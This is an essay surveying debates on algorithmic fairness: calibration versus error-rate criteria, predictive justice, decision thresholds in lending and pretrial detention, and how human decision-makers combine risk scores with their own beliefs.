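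- **Equal detention rates.** Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the COMPAS data to show that equalising detention rates by race would lead to more violent crime by released defendants, and to the detention of more people who would have committed none. For Beigang, this shows at most that detention is not a burden to allocate by equal rates. Equal rates might still be right for other goods.
- **The declined student loan.** Suppose a lender satisfies separation, so that equal shares of the students who would repay get loans in each group. One of them turns the loan down. Gölz and colleagues pointed out that the lender might then have to withdraw another group's offers to restore equality, which seems absurd. Beigang answers that separation is better understood here as a test of the predictions, and those do not change when a student goes elsewhere.

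The first reply is the most convincing. The third works only for someone who accepts the predictive reading. Beigang supports that reading by saying that decisions cannot be true or false positives, but researchers do count how many of the people a judge detains would not have offended. Anyone who wants equal access to loans among students who would repay still has the original problem.

A system can also pass both of Beigang's tests and still treat two groups differently, because Beigang checks the decision rule on the assumption that predictions are perfect, while a real court applies it to imperfect ones. Suppose that, among people who will not offend, the average score is 0.4 in both groups. In group A they all score 0.4, while in group B half score 0.1 and half score 0.7. Future offenders have the same scores in both groups. Comparing average scores, as Beigang does in the monitoring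 example, will show no bias. A rule of monitoring everyone above 0.5 also passes, because with perfect predictions it would pick out only offenders. Yet among people who will not offend, the system monitors half of those in group B and none of those in group A. Comparing the full spread of scores would reveal this difference, but so would checking the final decisions.

Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, make a similar distinction, using "fair" only for predictions and "just" only for the rule that allocates goods. They say a bank that lends to the people most likely to repay may be following a just principle even if its model unfairly underestimates women's chances of repaying. They also describe a university department that predicts researchers' future citation records. It could interview the top tenth of job candidates, on the principle of desert,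 or offer a support programme to the bottom tenth of its staff, on the principle of need. An underestimate could keep a candidate from getting an interview, or get a staff member a place on the programme.

Kuppler and colleagues set an unusually demanding standard for predictions. Errors must be unrelated to any personal characteristic, legally protected or not, because everyone has the same claim to a good prediction. Race or sex may deserve special attention in the decision, but not in the prediction. They admit that no one can fully verify this standard, since errors may depend on unrecorded facts. They suggest measuring how much of the variation in errors the recorded facts can explain, and treating a large share as a warning.

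### A fair score with unequal error rates

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a predictive algorithm can be perfectly fair even if people use it for nefarious purposes or only to satisfy their curiosity. Hedden reviews eleven statistical criteria and concludes that only calibration might be necessary for fairness.

The argument relies on a thought experiment about coins. People sit in two rooms, and each person has a coin with a known probability of landing heads. An algorithm uses that probability as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No algorithm could do better, and this one doesn't use the room to make its predictions. Here is a version with invented numbers.

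| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 90% for ten coins, 10% for ten | 60% for ten coins, 40% for ten |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Coins predicted to land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, expected tails | 1 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 1 / 10 = **10%** | 4 / 10 = **40%** |
| Precision | 9 / 10 = 90% | 6 / 10 = 60% |

The rooms have the same base rate, but the false positive rate is four times as high in room B. It is hard to see what anyone there could complain about. Hedden's own example satisfies calibration but violates all ten of the other criteria. If calibration failed, the same score would be stronger evidence about people in one group than in the other, and Hedden counts that as treating people differently because of their group. On this view, unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, but they are not unfair in themselves.

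But calibration alone is a weak guarantee. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, point out that a model that gave every person their group's base rate would be perfectly calibrated. In ProPublica's data, every black defendant would then score 0.51 and every white defendant 0.39, so a judge could not use the scores to distinguish one black defendant from another. They therefore also require the model to be about equally good in each group at separating people who will have the outcome from people who will not.

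Petersen and colleagues, like Hedden, assess scores apart from their use, partly because developers may not know what cut-offs others will choose. They also correct a common misreading of the impossibility theorems, which show that calibration and separation conflict when both apply to the same output. Someone can still turn calibrated scores into yes-or-no labels with equal error rates.

Other philosophers doubt that fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't consider ordinary hiring biased just because it isn't calibrated, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. Hu, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A score may be calibrated for men and women, or for black and white people, but only a perfectly accurate model would be calibrated for every group. So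 calibration for a few chosen groups doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone.

### Predictive justice

*People are not coins*, another reply to Hedden, holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Lazar and Stone (2023) note in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that the coin example has no stakes and no history of injustice, and that an innocent statistical fact explains the whole difference between the rooms. They say the setup would start to seem less fair if people played repeatedly and won or lost something each time, and the complaint would be stronger still if there were a background of injustice.

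Lazar and Stone propose a principle of predictive justice, under which a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged groups. They don't specify how large a decline is disproportionate, but some cases seem clear. Suppose a model is right about 80% of people in a disadvantaged group and 90% in an advantaged one. If better data would raise accuracy for the disadvantaged group to 86% and lower it for the advantaged group to 89%, the developer should probably make the change. If accuracy for the advantaged group would instead fall to 70%, the principle probably wouldn't require the change.

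The trade-off may not be necessary. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) notes that adding more examples from a minority group to the training data can improve predictions for that group without making them worse for anyone else. It also says that unequal predictive performance could itself amount to discrimination under EU law, where that law covers the model.

The reason for the principle is that societies often treat advantaged people as the norm and build their tools accordingly. Lazar and Stone give the example of exam-monitoring software that works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed around lighter skin. Such tools result from injustice and help sustain it. The wrong is worse when the poor performance is easy to avoid, when its cause is unjust, and when a powerful organisation endorses the model.

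Lazar and Stone think norms for decisions matter more than norms for predictions, but they give two main reasons for judging predictions separately. People often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, and this becomes circular if they can judge the prediction only by the decisions it leads to. Engineers who are responsible for social outcomes might also adjust predictions to suit their own idea of a just society, bypassing the democratic process. Lazar and Stone would instead have engineers test a model across a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to those with the authority to make it. But which thresholds are reasonable depends on what they will trigger, so the analysis still depends partly on how the score is used.

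Performance may not explain every moral difference between models either. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two crime-tracking algorithms that operate in the same unjust society and spread their harms unevenly across groups. One still seems morally worse than the other, and the paper argues that neither predictive justice nor the other leading theories fully explain why.

### Wronging someone by believing something

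Lazar and Stone relate their theory to doxastic wronging, the idea that people can wrong others by what they believe about them. Suppose a shop assistant sees a black customer reach into a coat pocket and concludes, because of the customer's race, that the customer is stealing, but treats them as usual. Philosophers who accept doxastic wronging can say that the assistant has wronged the customer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a discussion of whether COMPAS predictions might involve a similar wrong, in addition to any biased sentences that result.

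The comparison is imperfect because a model doesn't believe anything. If there is a wrong, the people who built the model or accept its output must have committed it. That fits with Lazar and Stone's attention to who endorses a model.

A score of 0.7 is more like a credence (a degree of confidence) than a belief. Quanbeck argues in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry* that beliefs themselves can wrong people but credences cannot, because beliefs have a special relationship with inquiry and blame. If so, the score may not wrong anyone, but an official who reads it and concludes "this man will offend again" may wrong him.

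Crawford's account in *Wronging in Believing* fits scores better. On this account, a belief can wrong someone when it rests on a principle of inference that they have a weighty enough reason to reject. A defendant might object to anyone inferring their risk from their friends' arrests, even if the inference is statistically sound. However, this objection concerns the evidence a model uses, whereas predictive justice concerns how well the model performs for different groups. Crawford's account helps explain how a prediction could be morally wrong in itself, but it does not establish Lazar and Stone's principle.

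### Jail or helpful services

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mayson (2019) and Grant (2023) for a hypothetical case in which the way a score is used seems to affect whether it is unfair. In this case, officials use COMPAS to decide who gets helpful services instead of who stays locked up. The labels and the later arrests are the same, but a false positive now means that someone gets help they did not need.

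COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. If a high-risk label leads to jail, black defendants wrongly labeled high risk have a strong complaint. If it leads to job training instead, they have little reason to object. The people with a complaint are then those who needed the training but were labeled low risk, which happened at a higher rate among white defendants. So the same error rates could support a complaint from either group, depending on what the label leads to.

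This is a serious problem for the view that unequal false positive rates make a score unfair however it is used. It is weaker support for the claim that the score itself becomes fair or unfair as its use changes. Scantamburlo and colleagues could reply that only the decision has changed, and that people were judging the decision all along.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, test calibration in a similar way. Ann and Bob get scores from a film recommendation service and treat each score as the chance that they will enjoy the film. Enjoying a film is worth 1, disliking it is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the true chance of enjoyment is *p*, watching is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so they watch anything that scores above 0.5. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, accurate scores give Ann an average benefit of:

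$$\int_{0.5}^{1}(2p-1)\,dp=0.25$$

If the service gives men scores that are 0.2 too high, Bob will watch every film with a true chance of enjoyment above 0.3, and his average benefit will fall to 0.21. Loi and Heitz count this as discrimination because miscalibration has left men worse off than women. Equal error rates might still leave men worse off. If men's mistakes were mostly films they had a 10% chance of enjoying, each of those films would reduce a man's benefit by 0.8 on average, while a woman who mistakenly chose a film she had a 40% chance of enjoying would lose only 0.2 on average.

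In their second case, a judge uses "high risk" and "low risk" labels. The cut-offs differ for men and women so that both groups have the same error rates, which leaves the labels uncalibrated. But the defendants do not use the labels to make their own choices. Loi and Heitz assume that what matters to defendants is how often the judge wrongly detains or releases people like them. Because those rates are equal for men and women, Loi and Heitz find no discrimination.

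This pair of cases is a stronger example than jail or services, because the two uses require different properties in the output. It is still less of a challenge to Hedden than it first appears, because Loi and Heitz assume that the detailed scores behind the judge's labels are calibrated, so the score could still meet Hedden's standard. The use of different cut-offs for men and women remains in dispute, and Hedden says this might itself be unfair.

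### What each view asks of the developer

Suppose a developer finds that a reoffending score is calibrated but its high-risk label has a much higher false positive rate for a disadvantaged group than for everyone else. What the developer should do next depends on which view they accept.

| View | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Only a decision system can be unfair | Give the court a sound prediction and the information it needs, including the gap, to choose a fair rule |
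| Predictions and allocations raise separate questions | Check the model for biased errors and correct them, but leave the principle of allocation to whoever sets the rule |
| Only calibration is necessary | Treat the gap as a reason to look for a fault, but not as a fault in itself |
| Predictions must meet a standard of justice | Find out what causes the gap, and improve the model for the disadvantaged group unless the cost to others is disproportionate |
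| Fairness depends on the likely use | Find out what the label will lead to before deciding which errors matter |

Some of the disagreement is only about words. If a court uses an accurate, calibrated score to detain people unjustly, Hedden can call the algorithm fair and its use unjust. Kuppler and colleagues can call the prediction fair and the allocation unjust, while Scantamburlo and colleagues would call the whole system unfair. They could all still agree on what the court did wrong and who should correct it.

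The two accounts disagree about a score that nobody has used. Lazar and Stone can criticise the county's model as unjust as soon as someone endorses it, if its poor performance for black defendants was avoidable. Scantamburlo and colleagues can call it a bad model and warn against using it, but on their account nobody has yet been treated unfairly. This disagreement matters most when a developer releases a model before it has a particular customer, because only Lazar and Stone could already object that the model is unjust.

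The views also differ on whose errors count. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for a disadvantaged group and 80% accurate for an advantaged one. Kuppler and colleagues would object, because they think everyone is entitled to an equally good prediction. The advantaged group would have no complaint under Lazar and Stone's principle, which protects only the disadvantaged. Hedden would ask only whether the scores were calibrated.

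In practice, the hardest disagreement to avoid is about when the developer needs to know how people will use the score. A developer can check calibration and overall accuracy without knowing this, and we can reasonably expect them to check both for each group before anyone relies on the model. But a developer cannot responsibly choose between reducing false positives and reducing false negatives without knowing whether a high score will lead to detention or a training course.

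## How a probability becomes a decision

A developer can't tell what a high score will lead to without knowing the cutoff that the court, bank or agency uses to choose between actions. Lending is the easiest case, because a bank can express most of its possible gains and losses in money.

### The lender's rule

Scantamburlo and colleagues derive a bank's rule from its expected utility, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant will repay. If the bank lends, it makes a profit of α when the applicant repays and loses β when the applicant defaults. If it refuses, it can use the money elsewhere and earn γ. Lending is better on average when:

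$$p\alpha-(1-p)\beta>\gamma$$

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *p*(α + β) > β + γ, so the bank should lend when:

$$p>\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The prediction model supplies only *p*. The other three numbers depend on the bank's interest rates, its losses on bad debts and its other investments, so two banks with the same model can have good business reasons to treat the same applicant differently.

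Suppose a default costs the bank 40, a repaid loan earns it 10, and it has no other use for the money, so γ is zero. The threshold is 40/50, or 0.80. One default cancels the profit on four good loans, so the bank needs more than four repayers for every defaulter to make money. If the profit on a good loan rises to 20, the threshold falls to 40/60, or 0.67. A better use for the money raises the threshold. With a profit of 10 and γ at 5, the bank would lend only above 0.90.

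Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, all with calibrated scores. In group A, 50 people score 0.9, 30 score 0.7 and 20 score 0.5. In group B, 20 people score 0.9, 50 score 0.7 and 30 score 0.5. On average, 76 people in group A and 68 in group B would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 0.80** | | |
| Applicants accepted | 50% | 20% |
| Good borrowers accepted | 45 / 76 = 59% | 18 / 68 = 26% |
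| Accepted applicants who repay | 45 / 50 = 90% | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| **Threshold 0.67** | | |
| Applicants accepted | 80% | 70% |
| Good borrowers accepted | 66 / 76 = 87% | 53 / 68 = 78% |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 66 / 80 = 83% | 53 / 70 = 76% |

Lowering the threshold shrank the gap in acceptance rates from 30 percentage points to 10, and from 33 points to 9 among people who would repay, without changing any scores. But the bank lost predictive parity, which it had at the higher threshold. An auditor who tested only the scores would get the same results at both thresholds.

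The gaps shrank because half of group B scored 0.7, between the two thresholds, compared with 30% of group A. A lower threshold doesn't always narrow the gap between groups. At 0.95 the bank would reject everyone, so lowering the threshold from there to 0.80 would open a gap of 30 points.

The reason for the higher profit also matters. If the bank's own funding became cheaper, its borrowers may be as likely to repay as before. If the bank raised its interest rate, some of them may struggle. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) write in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a higher loan premium can reduce the chance of repayment. If the higher rate left people who scored 0.7 with a 65% chance of repaying, the bank would lose money on them again.

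Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore want developers to deliver probabilities rather than yes-or-no predictions. A developer who aims for the fewest mistakes will usually label everyone who scores above 0.5 as "will repay". With a profit of 10 and a loss of 40, the bank makes an average of 5 on each applicant who scores 0.9 and loses an average of 5 on each who scores 0.7. If it follows its own threshold of 0.8, it can expect to make 350 from the two groups. If it lends to everyone labelled "will repay", it can expect to lose 50.

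A bank that also wants its decisions to satisfy a fairness measure can look for the most profitable rule that does so. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite proofs that, for equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates, the best such rule gives each group its own cut-off. For predictive parity, the best rule sometimes accepts a group's applicants below a cut-off and rejects those above it.

Equal acceptance rates would reduce the bank's expected profit in the first case from 350 to 200. The bank could lend to 30 more people in group B, losing 5 on each on average, or turn away 30 people in group A who would each have earned it 5. Both policies satisfy independence and reduce profit by the same amount. Only the first helps group B, but the fairness measure gives the bank no reason to prefer it.

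Courts face the same choice of threshold, though they cannot measure the stakes in money as easily. In *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, Wheeler uses this choice to explain why some critics say bail algorithms release too many people while others say they punish too many. A tool might estimate that someone has a 30% chance of committing a crime within three months. The people who set the threshold decide whether that is low enough for release.

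Even a well-chosen threshold will lead to bad decisions if the probabilities are wrong for the place that uses it. In some jurisdictions that use the PSA, the pretrial tool that researchers tested in Dane County, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its developers' data. Wang and colleagues say that this leads to too much detention.

### Risk and the benefit of help

The lender's rule uses the same α and β for every applicant. Narayanan observes that predictive modellers often assume costs and benefits are the same for everyone, and gives an example in which this assumption fails. Two students are both at risk of dropping out of college. One is struggling academically, while the other doesn't value college and plans to leave to run an investor-backed technology startup. Academic counselling would help the first student much more.

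With some invented numbers, the mistake is easy to see. Suppose the struggling student has a 60% chance of dropping out, and tutoring would reduce it to 30%. The founder has an 80% chance, and tutoring would reduce it to 78%. A college with one tutoring place that ranks students by risk will give it to the founder. It should instead compare how much the help would change each student's chances:

$$P(\text{drops out}\mid\text{no help})-P(\text{drops out}\mid\text{help})$$

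This difference is 30 points for the struggling student and 2 for the founder. The college would waste its tutoring place even if the dropout model were perfectly calibrated.

The difference tutoring makes is harder to estimate than the risk of dropping out. Past records show who dropped out, but students who had tutoring may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The college could offer tutoring places at random and compare the results, but it would have to wait for students to leave or graduate, and the results might not apply at another college. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who collected this kind of evidence for each setting would give up much of the appeal of prediction tools, because customers could no longer start using them straight away.

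Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems. Narayanan recommends their overview of research that combines machine learning with methods for finding causes to address intervention problems, where the aim is to choose the action that will do the most good.

Some decisions need only a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so a forecast is enough. They argue that many policy problems are of this kind, but Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem in which someone could choose the best intervention without modelling its effects. Lending is closer to the umbrella case than tutoring is, because the bank's profit depends directly on repayment. But the bank still has to decide what interest rate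 to charge, and the rate can affect whether the borrower repays.

A threshold can also lead officials to consider too few options. If a court asks only whether a defendant's risk is high enough for jail, it may not consider whether a reminder or a lift would get the defendant to court. Wang and colleagues argue that officials who rely on prediction neglect other ways to reduce missed court dates.

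A decision may also affect people other than the one who was scored. Narayanan cites a study which argued that giving scarce COVID-19 vaccines to the most socially active people would save many more lives than giving them to the oldest, because it would protect the people they met. Even so, the policy might be wrong, because it could reward risky behaviour and neglect a duty to protect frail people. But an agency that ranked people only by their own risk of dying would not consider it at all.

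### What the model predicts and what people want

A bank's model predicts repayment, which is the outcome the bank wants. In other settings, the outcome in the data is often a substitute for something harder to measure, as when the PSA predicts arrests instead of crimes. Wang and colleagues call this a target-construct mismatch, because the target that the model predicts differs from the construct that the decision-maker cares about.

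Employers want people who will do the job well, but hiring tools can predict something very different. Developers have built them to predict sales representatives' sales, whether flight attendants stay a year, and tutors' average client ratings. A salesperson can close many deals while being rude to customers and making colleagues miserable. If a company hires by predicted sales alone, each new employee may look like a good choice while the company's total sales eventually fall. Student ratings of teachers are notoriously biased, so a model that accurately predicts a tutor's ratings would reproduce that bias.

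No threshold can correct a score that leaves out something the decision-maker cares about. If a company raises its cut-off from the top 20% of predicted sales to the top 5%, it will be more selective about sales but may become worse at choosing people who work well with others.

Target-construct mismatch is one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues make to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about them based on the prediction. An example would be a college that predicted each applicant's first-year grades this way and admitted those with the highest predictions. The term does not cover admitting everyone above a fixed test score or training a model to imitate admissions officers.

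Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones to study closely. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. The 2024 journal version, *Against Predictive Optimization*, puts this slightly differently, saying the concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

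Another objection is that the predictions are often poor. In 2017, the healthcare company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random person who has the outcome higher than a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A hospital that chose its alert threshold using Epic's figures would have had far more false alarms and missed cases than it expected.

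The review makes a good case for asking developers to justify their tools, but a weaker one for rejecting all such tools, because the alternatives have some of the same problems. A manager who interviews a salesperson also has to guess at future performance from poor evidence, and a rule based on qualifications can also measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement can be noisy, costly and biased. They also point out that simple formulas, which people can work out by hand, are often about as accurate as machine learning, so an agency can sometimes make consistent decisions without a complex model.

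What an agency needs to predict also depends on its idea of a just allocation. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, consider an employment agency with a limited number of support programmes. It might predict who will still be unemployed after six months, but several principles of justice would direct it to other facts about jobseekers:

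| Principle | Who gets support |
|---|---|
| Equality | Jobseekers get places so that the agency eventually serves them all equally |
| Desert | Those who have contributed most to public welfare or, on another view, members of historically marginalised groups |
| Sufficiency | Those whose resources fall below a set minimum |
| Priority | Those in the greatest economic hardship or social exclusion first |
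| Equality of opportunity | Everyone who is equally eligible has the same real chance of a place |

Under sufficiency, the agency may need only a jobseeker's current income and savings, which it could ask for. It could not learn who was poor from even an excellent forecast of unemployment. A wealthy engineer between jobs might have a high risk of staying unemployed for six months but not need public support.

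### Better predictions or more help

Agencies that allocate help usually treat the number of places as fixed and ask who should get them. Narayanan objects that nothing is truly fixed, since an agency could fund more places with the money it spends on data collection and modelling. He cites Juan Carlos Perdomo (2024) and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025) for the finding that, under certain conditions, people are better off when the agency expands access and accepts a slightly less accurate model.

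For example, suppose an agency can afford 100 training places, and half of the people its current model selects will benefit, so it helps 50 people. A better model would raise that share to 60% but cost the same as 20 places, so the agency would help only 48 people. At that price, the new model would be worth buying only if it raised the share above 62.5%. If it cost the same as 10 places, the agency would help 54 people and should probably buy it.

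The calculation, like a comparison of models by accuracy alone, leaves out some things that could favour either choice. A model is mostly a one-off cost, so it may pay for itself over several years. But collecting more data may intrude on people's privacy, and with every extra place the agency turns away fewer eligible people.

### How much risk could justify jail

The harms and benefits of pretrial detention fall on different people and have no market price. Narayanan notes that most studies comparing judges with algorithms avoid the question of where to set the threshold. They may show that using a model could reduce crime without jailing more people, or reduce jailing without increasing crime, but they leave others to decide how much crime must be prevented to justify a given amount of jailing.

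Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, try to answer this question with a survey. They start from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court allowed detention to prevent future crime when the government's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty. Pretrial detention is not supposed to be a punishment. Stevenson and Mayson infer that it must prevent more harm than it causes, and that a court may not discount the harm to the detainee. They say they are taking the law as it stands, without endorsing it as the best policy.

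Their rule has the same structure as the lender's. Let *p* be the probability that a person will commit a certain crime if released, *V* the harm to the victim and *J* the harm of jail to the detainee. Detention can be justified only if:

$$p>\frac{J}{V}$$

Researchers often estimate such harms by asking people how much they would pay to avoid them. But a rich person can offer more than a poor person to avoid the same harm. Stevenson and Mayson therefore asked people to compare jail and crime directly, a method they call relative harm valuation.

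Stevenson describes the procedure in UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, say, spending a month in jail and being burgled. Anyone who preferred the month in jail got the same question with a longer stay, such as a year. After a few choices, respondents said how much time in jail would be as bad as the burglary. They did the same for robbery and serious assault.

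The survey had respondents imagine both jail and burglary happening to them. Stevenson feared that if it instead described a man facing jail and a woman facing burglary, respondents would assume the man had done something wrong and care less about his suffering.

The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class. According to Mayson and Stevenson's article in The Appeal, *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third that they or a loved one had been a crime victim. The median answers in those groups were almost the same as in the whole sample.

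These answers imply very high thresholds. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, *J*/*V* is 1, so jailing someone for a month prevents as much harm as it causes only if they would certainly have committed the assault. A two-week stay might be justified if the person had a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time, assuming two weeks do half the harm of a month.

Risk scores fall far short of this. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS in which people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. If that offence was as harmful as a serious assault, the detentions would cause 40 times the harm they prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who should be detained on this basis, and that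 detention to prevent crime should be rare. On any given day, almost 500,000 people are in American jails awaiting trial.

Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge a strong intuition that a detainee's suffering should count for less than a victim's, especially when there is credible evidence that the detainee threatened a particular person, but they say it is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Even if a court gave harm to a detainee one-tenth the weight of harm to a victim, the risk needed to justify a month in jail would be 10%, four times the risk in the top COMPAS group. The court would have to cut the weight to one-fortieth for detention to break even for that group.

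The 2.5% figure may also be too low, because it counts arrests, and not every violent crime leads to one. If only one in four did, the real risk would be 10%. The conclusion would still hold at that risk, but if the court also gave the detainee's harm one-tenth of the weight, jailing the top group would just break even. The result also depends on how serious the crimes are. The survey did not cover murder or rape, which are far worse than the assaults it asked about, but some violent offences are less serious than those assaults.

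Another objection is that people may not be able to imagine jail or a violent crime accurately. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson and Mayson accept this, along with the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, who had independently developed the same method. People with relevant experience gave similar answers, which is some reassurance, though that group includes people whose only experience was having a loved one in jail. Bambauer and Roth also found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid incarceration, a difference Stevenson and Mayson did not find. If people differ this much, it is unclear why the median answer should set the threshold for everyone.

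The survey also measures harm only to the victim and the detainee. Crime can frighten a neighbourhood, and jail can leave a family without a parent or an income. Stevenson and Mayson expect indirect harms on both sides and doubt that they would change the main result. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, a study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, cites research showing that detention reduced crime before the case ended, though some studies found that it increased crime afterwards. If so, counting only the crimes prevented before trial overstates the benefit of detention. The survey also doesn't address detention to prevent flight, which Stevenson and Mayson consider a secondary concern in practice.

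The result is therefore more useful for challenging current practice than for setting a precise threshold. Even if a court rejected the exact figure for how much jail time is as bad as an assault, it would still have to explain why a 2.5% risk justifies a month in jail.

Judges may have personal reasons to use a lower threshold than this analysis supports. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the newspapers may report it, and in extreme cases the judge may lose their job. If the judge jails someone who would have done nothing wrong, nobody can know. Stevenson thinks this asymmetry may help explain why judges detain so many people.

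But a judge may know something the score leaves out. A defendant in the top COMPAS group who has just threatened a witness may pose a much higher risk than the group's 2.5% average. Mayson and Stevenson accept that detention may be justified when danger is acute, but say that even then, a court should first ask whether something less restrictive than jail would be enough.

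## How a score combines with the decision-maker's own beliefs

A judge who reads a risk score usually already has an opinion of the defendant, and an employer who reads a prediction about an applicant may have one too. The final decision depends on how the person combines that opinion with the score. This matters for the common practice of keeping group membership, such as race or gender, out of the model to try to make a score fairer. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that this practice can remove a disparity when a machine makes the decision but fail to remove it when a person does.

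### An employer with a mistaken belief

Suppose an employer wants to guess what applicants would score on a maths test marked out of 100. Group A's true average is 51 and group B's is 49, a difference of 2. Before seeing any prediction, the employer believes the averages are 58 and 48, a difference of 10.

Gillis and colleagues assume that the employer can see each applicant's group, wants only to guess accurately, understands how the prediction was made, and updates by Bayes' rule, which here means giving more weight to more precise sources of information. In this example, individual marks have a variance of 100 around their group's average. The employer's prior belief about each group's average has a variance of 4, or a typical error of 2 marks. The prediction model has learned from 100 past test-takers, 50 from each group.

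A group-blind prediction gives the employer one average for everybody, which should be about 50, while the employer expected 53. An average of 100 people is twice as precise as the employer's own guess, so the employer moves two-thirds of the way to 50, from 53 to 51. Because the employer can't tell from a single average which group did worse than expected, it lowers both group estimates by 2 marks, from 58 and 48 to 56 and 46, and the difference is still 10.

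A group-aware prediction gives a separate average for each group, about 51 for group A and 49 for group B. Each average is again twice as precise as the employer's belief, so the employer moves two-thirds of the way towards it. The employer's estimate for group A falls from 58 to 53.3, and the estimate for group B rises from 48 to 48.7. The difference between the groups shrinks from 10 to about 4.7.

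The same result comes from a formula. Let *b* be the difference the employer believes in, *d* the true difference, *s*² the variance of individual marks, *v* the variance of the employer's belief about each group, and *n* the number of training cases, split equally between the groups. With group-aware predictions, the expected disparity in the employer's estimates is:

$$\frac{s^2b+\frac{n}{2}vd}{s^2+\frac{n}{2}v}=\frac{100\times10+50\times4\times2}{100+50\times4}=\frac{1400}{300}\approx4.7$$

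If a machine made the decisions instead, it would simply use the predictions, and the ranking of the two designs would reverse.

| Expected disparity | Group-blind prediction | Group-aware prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides | 0 | 2 |
| The employer decides | 10 | 4.7 |

An auditor who tested only the predictions would prefer the group-blind model, although it leads to more than twice the disparity of the model that uses group membership once the employer is involved. With enough training data, using group membership makes automated predictions more accurate but raises the disparity from 0 to 2, which is the usual trade-off between accuracy and equality. For this employer, using group membership both improves accuracy and reduces the disparity.

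With 400 training cases instead of 100, the group-aware prediction would reduce the employer's disparity further, to 2.9. The group-blind prediction would leave it at 10 however many cases the developer added, as long as half came from each group. With an unequal split, an average that differed from what the employer expected would change the employer's belief about the larger group more, which could increase or reduce the disparity.

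The reversal depends on the employer overestimating the difference between the groups. For an employer who believed the groups were equal, the disparity would stay at zero with the group-blind prediction but rise to 1.3 with the group-aware one. A developer who doesn't know what the decision-makers believe therefore can't tell which prediction will produce the smaller disparity.

It also depends on the data measuring the right thing. Suppose two groups behave identically, but heavier policing of one creates a difference of 6 points in arrest records. A judge who starts out believing the groups differ by 3 points, and is otherwise like the employer, would raise that estimate to 5 after seeing group-aware predictions. The judge would be mistaking a difference in policing for a difference in the defendants' behavior.

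### When group information doesn't correct the decision

If the variance of the employer's belief were 1 instead of 4, the group-aware prediction would reduce the disparity only to 7.3. Some people hold their beliefs too firmly for evidence to change them. Economists call such a belief a dogmatic prior, and it has a variance of zero. If the employer held one, the disparity would stay at 10 with either prediction.

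An employer might instead know that the true difference is 2 marks but take another 8 off everyone in group B out of dislike. The disparity is again 10, but better information can't reduce it because the employer has made no factual mistake. Before the tool arrived, this employer's decisions would have looked the same as the mistaken employer's, but only the mistaken employer would respond to the group-aware prediction.

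People may also not update their beliefs as the model assumes. Some follow a machine's output even when they have good reason to doubt it (automation bias), and others accept advice more readily when it fits their existing beliefs about a group (selective adherence). Suppose the employer adopts the prediction outright in some cases and updates by Bayes' rule in the rest. The group-blind prediction then produces a smaller disparity than the group-aware one only if the employer adopts it outright in more than about 73% of cases. But an employer who accepted group-specific averages only when they confirmed a large difference between groups would get little of the benefit of the group-aware prediction.

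Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The PSA, the pretrial tool from Dane County, uses past convictions and missed court dates, which a judge may also have seen in the file. A judge who treats a high score as independent confirmation of a bad record gives that record too much weight. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect and work out when it makes advice harmful.

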